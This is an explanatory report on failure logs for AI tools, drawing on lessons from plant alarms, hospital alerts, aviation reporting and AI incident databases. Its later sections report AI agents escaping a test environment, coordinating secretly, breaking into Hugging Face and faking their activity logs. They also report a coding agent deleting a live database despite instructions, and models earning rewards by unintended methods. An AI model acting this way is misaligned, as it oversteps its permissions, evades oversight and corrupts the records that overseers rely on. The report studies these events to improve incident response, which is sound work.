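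According to AWS's *Gaining adoption*, teams answer the review questions while they design, build and launch a service, and then at least once a year. Experienced engineers called Ops Champions challenge the answers. Without that challenge, a busy team could answer every question from memory. AWS's *Iteration* describes how Ops Champions also read new Corrections of Errors and revise the questions. AWS says the reviews make its incidents fewer, shorter and smaller, but gives no figures.

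The invoice company could fit its questions for other teams on one page. The first might be "Does your tool rely on a record that someone else updates by hand, and how would you find out if they missed an update?" The guidance would suggest comparing a sample of records with their sources every month, and would link to the log entries for the 40 holds a week that outdated supplier records had caused. Most wrong holds would never lead to a question, because their causes, such as a badly written duplicate rule for rent invoices, would not be relevant to a team like payroll.

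## Results from plant alarms and hospital alerts

The invoice company's savings are invented, and AWS gives no figures for its reviews. Chemical plants and hospitals have struggled with false alarms for decades, and some have published alarm counts from before and after they tackled the problem. Most of their alarms follow fixed rules that people wrote, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI tools.

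### The Milford Haven refinery

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and control screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. So many alarms went off during the emergency that operators responded less effectively.

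Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three recommendations that HSE made in 1997. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, there should be no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on someone responding to an alarm. A 1998 research report for HSE concluded that the refinery's problems were widespread in industry and preventable. Two documents now guide most of this work: EEMUA 191, from a British association of companies that use engineering equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard first published in 2009.

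*Make some alarming moves*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, gives the ISA-18.2 guideline for how many alarms an operator should face. An average of one every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. These limits apply even if every alarm is real, so a tool with perfect precision can still overwhelm the people who have to respond.

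### Sorting and justifying plant alarms

Under ISA-18.2, an alarm is a nuisance if it sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or stays on after someone has taken the corrective action, according to E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*. Engineers classify nuisance alarms by mechanism because each mechanism has its own remedy.

| Class | What happens | Usual remedy |
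|---|---|---|
| Chattering | A reading hovers around its limit, and the alarm keeps switching on and off | A short delay, a filter or a dead-band |
| Stale or standing | The alarm stays on for hours or days | Repair the fault, or remove the alarm if nobody needs to act |
| Wrong operating state | Equipment that is meant to be off sets off an alarm | Make the alarm depend on whether the equipment is running |
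| Linked alarms | One fault sets off many alarms | Group them under one or two main alarms |

A dead-band is a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. A pressure alarm might start at 10 bar and clear only at 9.5, so small fluctuations around 10 don't set it off repeatedly. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) describes how engineers tune these settings by comparing false alarms with misses, as the accounts team did with its threshold. It also cites an analysis of a three-day flood of alarms, which found that two main alarms would have been enough.

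Many plants start with their most frequent alarms, known as "bad actors". A plant in Liverpool had 10,000 configurable alarms and was handling more than 4.5 alarms every ten minutes, over twice the manageable maximum. Control Global reports that the plant's team reduced the bad actors partly by locking out alarms on equipment that was out of service.

Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, in *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, compare working down such a list to Whac-A-Mole, because new bad alarms keep replacing the old ones if nobody has agreed what deserves an alarm. The three are engineers at the chemical company Solvay, whose plant in Pasadena, Texas, opened in 2015 with serious alarm problems. Most alarms had the top priority, "critical", by default. Operators had three to four pages of stale alarms on their screens, and someone had left the alarm horn switched off because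 it sounded so often. Equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing, which interrupted production.

Solvay followed ISA-18.2. Its team first measured the alarm system's performance and wrote a policy on what counts as an alarm. It then justified each alarm, a step called rationalisation, and kept only those that signalled something unexpected that an operator could act on. The team recorded each alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. Operators can now call up those notes when the alarm sounds. Operators from every shift took part in the work.

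The team worked through about 9,000 alarms in six months. Operators faced 84% fewer alarms, standing alarms fell to between 10 and 12, and the plant switched the horn back on. The number of standing alarms was still above the recommended limits. Automation World's *It's Hard to Keep a Bad Alarm Down* gives these limits as fewer than ten under EEMUA's guidance and fewer than five under ISA's, and the oil and gas industry average as 50.

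A drop of 84% is too large to be ordinary variation, and the team can identify the changes that caused much of it. For example, a pump's low-pressure alarm no longer goes off just because the pump is off. But a new plant's alarms might have fallen somewhat anyway as engineers fixed its early faults, and Solvay had no similar plant to compare it with. The engineers were also describing their own project, and they report fewer production delays without giving a count. The insurer lowered the plant's premium and gave it its highest rating, which only 6% of its customers hold. This gives an outside opinion of the plant's risk, but it doesn't show whether the plant had fewer accidents.

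The workload was smaller than the 9,000 justifications suggest. The team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, or about 66 hours in all, which leaves about 26 seconds per alarm. The team must have prepared much of the work beforehand or dealt with similar alarms together. exida's *Specialty chemical producer executes successful DIY alarm rationalization* describes another company that copied its decisions across similar equipment and handled more than 900 alarms a day. The company cut its enabled alarms, meaning those that could go off, by 72%, from 17,188 to 4,773. Operators may have noticed little difference if the deleted alarms seldom went off.

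### Weekly or monthly reviews

PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, first proposed weekly alarm reviews when it wrote rules for control rooms. Companies would have had to look for false alarms and for events that should have set off an alarm but didn't. The industry objected. One company estimated that weekly reviews would cost it $52,000 a year, and others said they would have to hire staff just to do them.

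In *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), the regulator, PHMSA, conceded that alarm conditions were unlikely to change much from week to week unless something significant had happened. It also dropped the search for missed alarms because companies would have had to go through their data in detail to find them. The rule still in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Control room management*, requires companies to identify, at least once a month, any safety-related points that have generated false alarms or had their alarms switched off. Companies must also review their alarm plan every year and correct any deficiencies.

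A monthly review suits a pipeline because its equipment seldom changes, but it may be too infrequent for an invoice tool whose vendor might release a new model every few weeks. The regulator's decision to drop the search for missed alarms is also a poor example for the invoice company to follow. Missed alarms are expensive to find on a pipeline, but the company can estimate its own misses from the weekly audit.

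### What an override means in a hospital

Hospital software alerts clinicians to problems such as drug interactions and overdue tests. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. An override doesn't show that the alert was wrong, so an accounts team can't treat these figures as false positive rates.

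Researchers judge whether each override was appropriate, which requires reading the patient's record. A doctor is right to override an alert about an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely, but wrong to dismiss a warning of a dangerous interaction out of habit. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews the override rate and the appropriateness of overrides separately.

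Clinicians may override an alert and still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%), but in 650 of those overrides they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have picked whichever reason closed the alert fastest. Others probably did respond to the problem, so counting all 742 overrides as false positives would badly misrepresent the alert's accuracy. A log needs a separate value for "acted on in another way".

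Asking people to pick a reason from a menu often produces little information. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which records who decided but not why. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

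Better menus of override reasons would help. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that clinicians gave many reasons that amounted to saying the alert was inaccurate. In other cases, they left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the note. If the invoice tool's menu offers "approved by manager", it should also prompt for the order number.

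### Finding broken rules in angry comments

At the Boston hospital group Partners HealthCare, a student reading the comments clinicians left when they overrode alerts noticed that some were furious. One clinician had typed "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" followed by 26 exclamation marks. The alert was a reminder to order blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. It also went off for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the tests.

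In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked whether such comments could systematically reveal broken rules. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules, for a total of 4,868, and compared them with patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the findings.

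| Finding | Rules | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62 | At least one alert went off contrary to the rule's stated logic |
| Could be improved | 13 | The rule worked as written but ignored something important in the patient's record |
| Not broken | 45 | Neither of these |

Seventy-five rules, or 27% of those active at the hospitals, were faulty. One bad alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so some of the 62 broken rules may have worked well most of the time. But the reviewers didn't look at the other 162 rules, which had too few comments. They also couldn't find rules that failed to fire when they should have, because clinicians can't comment on an alert they never see. Aaron and colleagues regard 27% as a lower bound.

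The comments often helped identify the repair as well. One alert warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but clinicians objected that the potassium was normal. The laboratory sometimes entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood sample was damaged) instead of a number, and the rule treated the word as a missing result. After a correction, the number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Correcting the cyclosporine rule did not significantly change how often it fired, but it was still worth doing because it stopped the rule from recommending unnecessary blood tests, a benefit that alert counts alone would not have shown.

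Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of ranking which rules to investigate first. They counted how many of the top 20 rules in each ranking were faulty. Twenty rules chosen at random would have included about 12 faulty ones.

| Ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 |

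The content of the comments was therefore a good guide, unlike their number. The classifier was barely better than a list of angry words and took much more work to set up, so the hospitals did without it. The 36,369 comments in the study came to about 55 a day, averaging 25 characters each, so a day's comments fill less than a page. The team that maintains the rules now gets all of them in a daily email, with the angry ones highlighted.

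The invoice company could do the same with its clerks' notes on 32 wrong holds a day, but only if the clerks wrote something useful. The Boston and Saudi clinicians behaved very differently, and one possible reason is that they had different expectations about whether anyone would read what they wrote.

Each comment still has to go into a class that suggests a repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists "design" as the main fault in several alerts with different problems. One alert about suicide risk relied on old diagnoses in a patient's file instead of the reason for the current admission, so it needs different data. Another, meant for patients entering hospital, went off when an outpatient clinician opened the record, so it needs a check on who is opening the record.

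### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned alert review into a competition called Clickbusters. In early 2020 the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of the alerts they saw, and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work. The hospital invited clinicians trained to customise its software, and other interested staff, to choose an alert and improve it.

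McCoy and colleagues, who ran it, described ten steps similar to the cycle of a failure log. Participants studied an alert's logic, history and acceptance rate, then reviewed a random sample of cases and asked the people who received the alert most often what was wrong with it. They checked the medical evidence, agreed changes with the people affected, tested the changes and measured the results.

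To help participants choose alerts, the organisers gave each group of alerts a burden score, which was its total appearances plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. Flu vaccination alerts, for example, appeared 39,740 times and had 6,681 such overrides, so they scored 106,550. The weighting serves the same purpose as ranking wrong holds by hours instead of by number. Participants earned more points for alerts with a heavy burden or complicated logic, and a third of the points for each alert depended on evaluating the change.

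| | Round 1 (March–May 2020) | Round 2 (June–September 2020) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left unchanged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Modified | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fewer appearances a week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

McCoy and colleagues report a reduction of 15.43%, but they added the percentages from the two rounds. The 71,227 weekly appearances removed were 14.6% of the original 488,425. One alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of those removed, or 57%. A primary care doctor with no certificate in customising the software had worked out that it was unnecessary. The other 83 reviews together removed about 30,000 appearances a week. A team with little time should therefore look first for an unnecessary alert that appears very often.

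The paper calls these appearances "clicks", which probably exaggerates the time saved. More than 90% of Vanderbilt's alerts did not interrupt anyone, and a clinician can ignore a note at the side of the screen without clicking.

The first round also coincided with the start of the Covid pandemic, when hospital visits changed sharply. McCoy and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the unmodified alerts as a comparison. If those had fallen by 20%, they counted only 80% of the fall in the modified alerts. This is better than no correction, but it doesn't remove the whole effect. If a modified alert fell from 1,000 a week to 800 while the unmodified ones also fell by 20%, the modification had no effect, but this method would still attribute 80% of the 200 fall, or 160, to it. The right calculation is to take 20% off the original 1,000 and compare the result with the actual 800.

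The two methods agree when someone turns an alert off completely, so the flaw doesn't affect the largest reduction. For the 42 modified alerts, the flaw could inflate the results if unmodified alerts were becoming less frequent, or understate them if unmodified alerts were becoming more frequent. Participants also chose their own alerts, and the ones that fired often may have become less frequent anyway.

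The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the lessons and data, and participants reported spending anywhere from two hours to more than 20. The hospital gained a group of clinicians who understood its alerts. Reviewers left 32 of the 84 alerts unchanged, which suggests that the prizes did not push them to change everything they looked at.

### Fewer alarms and less harm

Neither Vanderbilt nor Solvay measured whether anyone was safer. Alarm counts are easy to collect, but a hospital can reduce them by loosening the limits. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) used past records to estimate the combined effect of looser limits and a ten-second delay.

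| Alarm | Existing limit | Looser limit | Largest possible fall with the delay | Limit anaesthetists considered reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% | 88% | 55% | 88% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 mmHg | 75 mmHg | 72% | 86 mmHg |
| Slow heart rate | 40 a minute | 35 a minute | 97% | 48 a minute |

The last column gives averages from a separate survey. For blood pressure and heart rate, the changes that removed the most alarms would have moved the limits further from what anaesthetists wanted. Nearly all the slow-heart alarms could disappear, which would look like a great success on a chart of alarm counts. The reductions in alarms are also maximum figures, because the researchers couldn't tell which readings would have gone on to cross the new limits.

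Few studies measure more than alarm counts. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026), a review of published research, found that better alarm management had possible benefits, such as fewer false alarms and faster responses to important ones. There was still limited direct evidence that it improved patient safety or reduced nurses' mental workload.

*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025), a study of anaesthesia staff, counted what it called adverse outcomes before and after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue. From a baseline group of 30, outcomes connected with the monitors' threshold settings fell from 25 to 14, and those connected with staff awareness of monitor alarms fell from 23 to 11. These categories describe how staff handled alarms, so they look more like lapses in practice than injuries. The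 figures have no comparison group. The statistics also need care, because the paper reports two falls from nine to three as significant at the 5% level, but its test value for them, 3.75, is just short of the 3.84 required.

People who examine alarms one at a time find many that are broken or pointless, and removing those cuts the number considerably. Fewer alarms could plausibly lead to fewer accidents, but this effect is largely unmeasured. An accounts team can count the money lost to bad invoices more easily than a hospital can count the injuries that an alert prevented.

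### Tools whose model or data keep changing

Alert rules can stop working even when nobody edits them. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults in hospital alerts were widespread and often long-lasting. Common causes included changes to codes, software upgrades and failures in other systems. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. At Partners HealthCare, an alert recommended beta blockers for heart patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed it under a neighbouring class.

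An AI tool depends on outside data in the same way. A hospital that replaces a scanner changes the images that a diagnostic model receives, and a supplier that redesigns its invoices changes what the invoice tool reads. PHMSA's practice of requiring checks after specific changes suits this problem better than its monthly interval does. It dropped a plan to check every pipeline reading and instead requires companies to check readings when they move equipment or alter displays, because errors are most likely then. The accounts team could replay its regression set whenever the vendor updates the model or someone changes the supplier file. If the vendor can update the model without telling anyone, a short replay every morning is safer.

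The team should investigate sudden falls in alerts as well as sudden rises. The 2016 study found that alerts which fail to go off are particularly hard to detect. A control chart would show a sharp fall in holds, but a busy team might welcome it without asking why. The chart wouldn't reveal a rule that had been wrong from the start, because the count would never change. Comments can expose such a rule if it produces false alarms, so Partners HealthCare reads them as well as monitoring alert rates, rule changes and code changes. A broken rule that has never gone off will show up only in tests or an audit sample.

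Justifying alarms one at a time is harder to apply to AI tools. Solvay can remove one pump's alarm without affecting any other, and Vanderbilt could switch off the chronic illness alert in one step. If a model gives every invoice a single score, people can't switch off one kind of hold, and retraining the model to fix one kind of error may change its other decisions. The method works for an AI tool only if the tool gives a specific reason for each hold, so that people can review and turn off each reason separately.

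A model can also be accurate without being helpful. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician at a Boston hospital said of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." The clinician often disagreed with the alert, but sometimes it may have been correct but late. Those late alerts would still count as successes in a measure of precision. A hospital could identify them by recording whether the clinician already suspected sepsis when the alert appeared. Another of the 15 clinicians interviewed was willing to tolerate false positives for more serious conditions, so a high override rate alone would not justify switching off an alert for such a condition.

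Findings about a changing tool also go out of date. Aaron and colleagues warn that an upgrade can break a rule that worked or fix one that didn't. An upgrade can also change how well an exception works, so one that the accounts team tested on version 4.2 of its tool should expire when version 4.3 arrives, even if its expiry date is two months away.

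## How a failure log differs from an incident report

An incident report describes one serious event and its causes, as the official summary of the Milford Haven explosion does. The Boston hospitals' daily email of clinicians' comments is closer to a failure log, because most of the alerts in it harmed nobody. Many organisations also collect reports of near misses, which fall between the two.

| | Failure log | Near-miss report | Incident report |
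|---|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | Any error, harmful or not | Harm was possible, and someone thought it worth reporting | Harm has happened or is about to, or the event meets a legal definition |
| Unit recorded | One decision by the tool | One event, as a person describes it | One event, which may involve thousands of decisions |
| Known denominator | Yes, if the company counts every case the tool handles | Rarely | Rarely |
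| Who reports | Clerks, auditors and software, as routine work | Staff who choose to | A manager or the company, sometimes by law |
| Speed | Usually the same day | Days | Hours to weeks |
| Audience | The team that runs the tool | The whole organisation or industry | Managers, regulators and the people affected |
| Confidentiality | Internal | Often shared without names | Varies, and a court may see it |
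| Purpose | Change the tool's policy | Find a hazard before it does harm | Explain the event, repair the damage and account for it |

The greatest practical difference is that a failure log has a denominator. The invoice company knows that its tool wrongly held 160 of 10,000 invoices, so it can calculate a rate and notice when the rate changes. If it kept only incident reports, it might have two one year and four the next, too few to show whether the underlying rate had risen. Even with a steady average of three a year, chance alone would produce four or more about one year in three.

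### Aviation's confidential reports

US pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and it removes names before adding a report to its public database. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

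The system has much in common with a failure log. A pilot can report lining up with the wrong runway even if the crew noticed in time and landed safely. At least two analysts read each report, and if a hazard is urgent, NASA warns whoever can correct it. At the invoice company, a forged invoice that the tool passed and a clerk happened to spot before payment would belong in an incident report as a near miss and in the failure log as a miss by the tool.

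But the pilot has to notice the mistake and decide to report it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites NASA as saying that its reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Airlines partly fill that gap by analysing the data that aircraft record in flight, for example to find approaches that were too fast or too steep. This is the closest thing in aviation to a failure log, because software picks out the events and the airline knows how many flights it checked.

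### HFACS and its four levels of cause

Aviation investigators also have a standard way to classify causes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed this four-level system from US military accidents, using the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents combine mistakes at the front line with older weaknesses higher up in the organization.

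| Level | What it covers | Example: the company pays a forged invoice that the tool had held |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by the person doing the work | A clerk released the invoice without ringing the supplier |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of the person, the team and the surroundings | It was the clerk's 60th hold that day |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor planning, weak oversight and known problems left alone | The manager knew that clerks skipped the calls |
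| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | The company paid clerks for each hold they cleared |

An investigator can record a cause at every level, which helps keep the inquiry from ending with the clerk. A failure log normally gives each entry one main class, chosen to indicate a repair. Finding causes at all four levels takes interviews, and at two hours per hold, 160 wrong holds a week would take 320 hours. The company could reserve four-level investigations for formal incidents and the most costly class in the log.

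HFACS describes human errors, so its second level needs adapting when an AI agent acts alone. A vague instruction or a missing record can contribute to an agent's error, as tiredness can to a person's. The upper two levels still apply because people choose the agent's permissions and decide how much checking to pay for.

### When hospital reports pile up

Hospitals copied aviation by asking staff to report errors and near misses. Many events still go unreported, as the US inspector general's figures showed, but hospitals have also collected more reports than anyone can study.

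England's national reporting system was receiving roughly two million reports a year by the end of the 2010s. Reading each one for five minutes would take about 100 people working full time. The safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in 2016 that healthcare had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them and acting on the results. A hospital that tries to increase reporting also can't easily interpret its own figures, because a 20% rise may mean that patients are in more danger or that staff are more willing to report incidents.

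A failure log could also fill up with unread entries, since the invoice company logs about 8,300 wrong holds a year. The weekly review is meant to prevent that, and the audit sample doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### What public AI databases can and can't measure

Several organisations publish collections of AI failures. Kumar and colleagues compare four of them with their own, the Agent Incident Registry.

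| Collection | What it gathers | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, each linked to public reports | Harms, with optional fields for causes and how independently the system acted |
| OECD AI monitor | Incidents and hazards, from groups of related news stories | Type of harm, severity, people affected and place |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies, chosen by hand from public sources | Risk, harm, sector and type of system |
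| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's cases, labelled again | Cause, type of risk and severity |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures about AI agents, 2022 to September 2026 | What the agent could do, what went wrong, who acted and whether anyone came to harm |

A count from any of these collections is the product of three things:

reported incidents = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that become public

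Suppose people use a tool three times as much as last year, its error rate halves and journalists become twice as likely to cover its mistakes. The number of reported incidents will triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) even though the tool has become more reliable. Incident collections record only the number of reports, not the usage, error rate or likelihood of coverage behind it. News coverage also favours dramatic errors, so the collections will never include a valid invoice that was paid three days late.

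The registry shows how strongly the choice of sources affects the figures. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of them, or 38%. Only five of those cases came from the 285 records that are demonstrations by researchers or responsibly reported security flaws. The other 179 came from the 202 records of attacks and failures in actual use. If researchers published another 285 flaws with the same rate of harm, the harm share would fall to about 24%, even though agents would be no safer.

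Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from the registry that fully autonomous systems are especially dangerous, because the records on these systems include many more failures from real use, and nobody knows how many such systems are running without trouble. Among records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 54% of those on fully autonomous systems involved harm, compared with 8% of those on simple assistants. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the overall harm share for generative AI agents from 24% to 40%.

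These collections are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a company hasn't had yet. The registry has 92 records of failures that no attacker triggered, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only cases with an attacker, so a company that relied on it would not test for failures like these.

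### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Its staff had seen warning signs for more than six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
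| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service that the agents used | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert, six days after the agents' last activity inside Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours and told Hugging Face the next day |

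The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. People noticed the first sign about 46 days before it began, and the June alert came two weeks before. So OpenAI had detected the behaviour, but the follow-up failed. The responders on 27 June might have decided differently if they had known that another team had seen agents leaving each other messages a month earlier. They could have learned this from a shared log with a class such as "agents getting round a restriction".

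OpenAI opened a formal incident on 5 July and closed the route the agents had been using, but the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet by a different route. As with some of Wu's repairs, fixing the immediate fault wasn't enough. Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI's models had sometimes earned rewards for completing tasks by methods their trainers hadn't intended.

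These signs are easier to recognise now than they were in May. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and OpenAI's staff had other alerts to handle. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, it might have acted sooner on some of the signs.

OpenAI is now writing escalation rules based on severity, which will also settle who can pause a test. The rules will cover attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past other companies' security controls. OpenAI says this behaviour didn't fit its existing safety or security categories.

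Agents can also tamper with the evidence. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing METR's independent investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board, 700 joined the attack and some faked parts of their activity logs. A company that lets agents act therefore needs a record that the agents can't edit.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

California's emergency services office decided that SB 53, the state's law on serious AI incidents, didn't apply to the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

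SB 53 sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. It covers the theft of a model or a loss of control over one only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke this and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that physically hurts nobody can easily fall outside all of these categories.

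| Rule | Who it applies to | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for the widest disruption (2024 text) | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
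| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | Start at the beginning of 2027 |
| US key practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | None, as they are voluntary | Published in October 2026 |

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. No federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout. Companies that break California's law can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

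Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It applies only to high-risk systems, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for those systems. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 should have little practical effect before those dates.

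The separate duty on developers of general-purpose models already applies. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta add that it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it and the European Commission's broader guidance isn't binding.

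The voluntary American practices have a much lower threshold. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.) The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

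Suppose the invoice company gives its tool more freedom. If the tool rewrites a supplier's record to clear its own hold, that could be a control incident even if the payment was correct. If its permissions block the attempt, that is a near miss. But if a forger hides an instruction in an invoice and the tool follows it, that would be an ordinary security incident. The agencies would not treat it as a control incident, because an attacker directed the action.

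The agencies also ask organisations to set criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses, but leave a common scoring system for future work. Pressure for stricter rules is growing. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training and testing, and requiring independent investigations of serious ones. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants a tougher version of it.

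These AI rules probably don't affect the invoice company, because it neither trains powerful models nor uses AI for a high-risk purpose, but older laws may. For example, if the tool emails one sole trader's bank details to another, the log would show a single minor error, but EU and UK data protection law may require the company to report it within 72 hours.

### When a log entry should become an incident

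If the accounts team waits for the law to define an incident, it will escalate almost nothing. It needs its own rule, simple enough for a clerk to apply in a minute. A single entry should become an incident if any of these is true:

- Someone has suffered a loss, or is about to, that the company can't easily put right.
- The tool got round a restriction, used access that nobody gave it or altered the record of what it did, even if it caused no harm.
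- A law, contract or insurance policy may set a deadline for reporting it.

A group of minor entries should become an incident in these cases:

- An error returns after the team has marked its cause as repaired.
- Two teams independently record the same unfamiliar behaviour.
- The errors fall mainly on one group of people.
- One class of errors costs more in a quarter than a single loss that the company would treat as an incident, unless the weekly group has agreed in writing to accept the cost.

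To apply the last test, suppose the company treats any loss above £10,000 as an incident. At about £20 each, the 40 weekly holds from outdated supplier records cost £10,400 over 13 weeks, so together they count as an incident. The 20 weekly holds from faulty logic cost £5,200 over the same period, which is below the threshold. The 50 weekly holds on one-off purchases cost £13,000, but the group may decide that checking large orders is worth that much.

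The test for errors that fall on one group matters most for tools that make decisions about people. A hiring tool might wrongly reject a few applicants each week, and each rejection would look minor as a log entry. If most of those applicants were women, the rejections together could amount to discrimination, which the EU definition of a serious incident may cover.

Under these rules, the behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have qualified immediately, because agents had reached the internet without permission. The June alert would also have qualified, because a second team had found the message board.

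Any clerk should be able to declare an incident. Only a named manager should be able to reject the declaration, in writing and on the same day. If the incident stands, the manager appoints someone to lead the response, restricts or pauses the tool, tells staff to preserve the records and checks for legal deadlines. The original entries stay in the log, linked to the incident, so the weekly counts remain complete.

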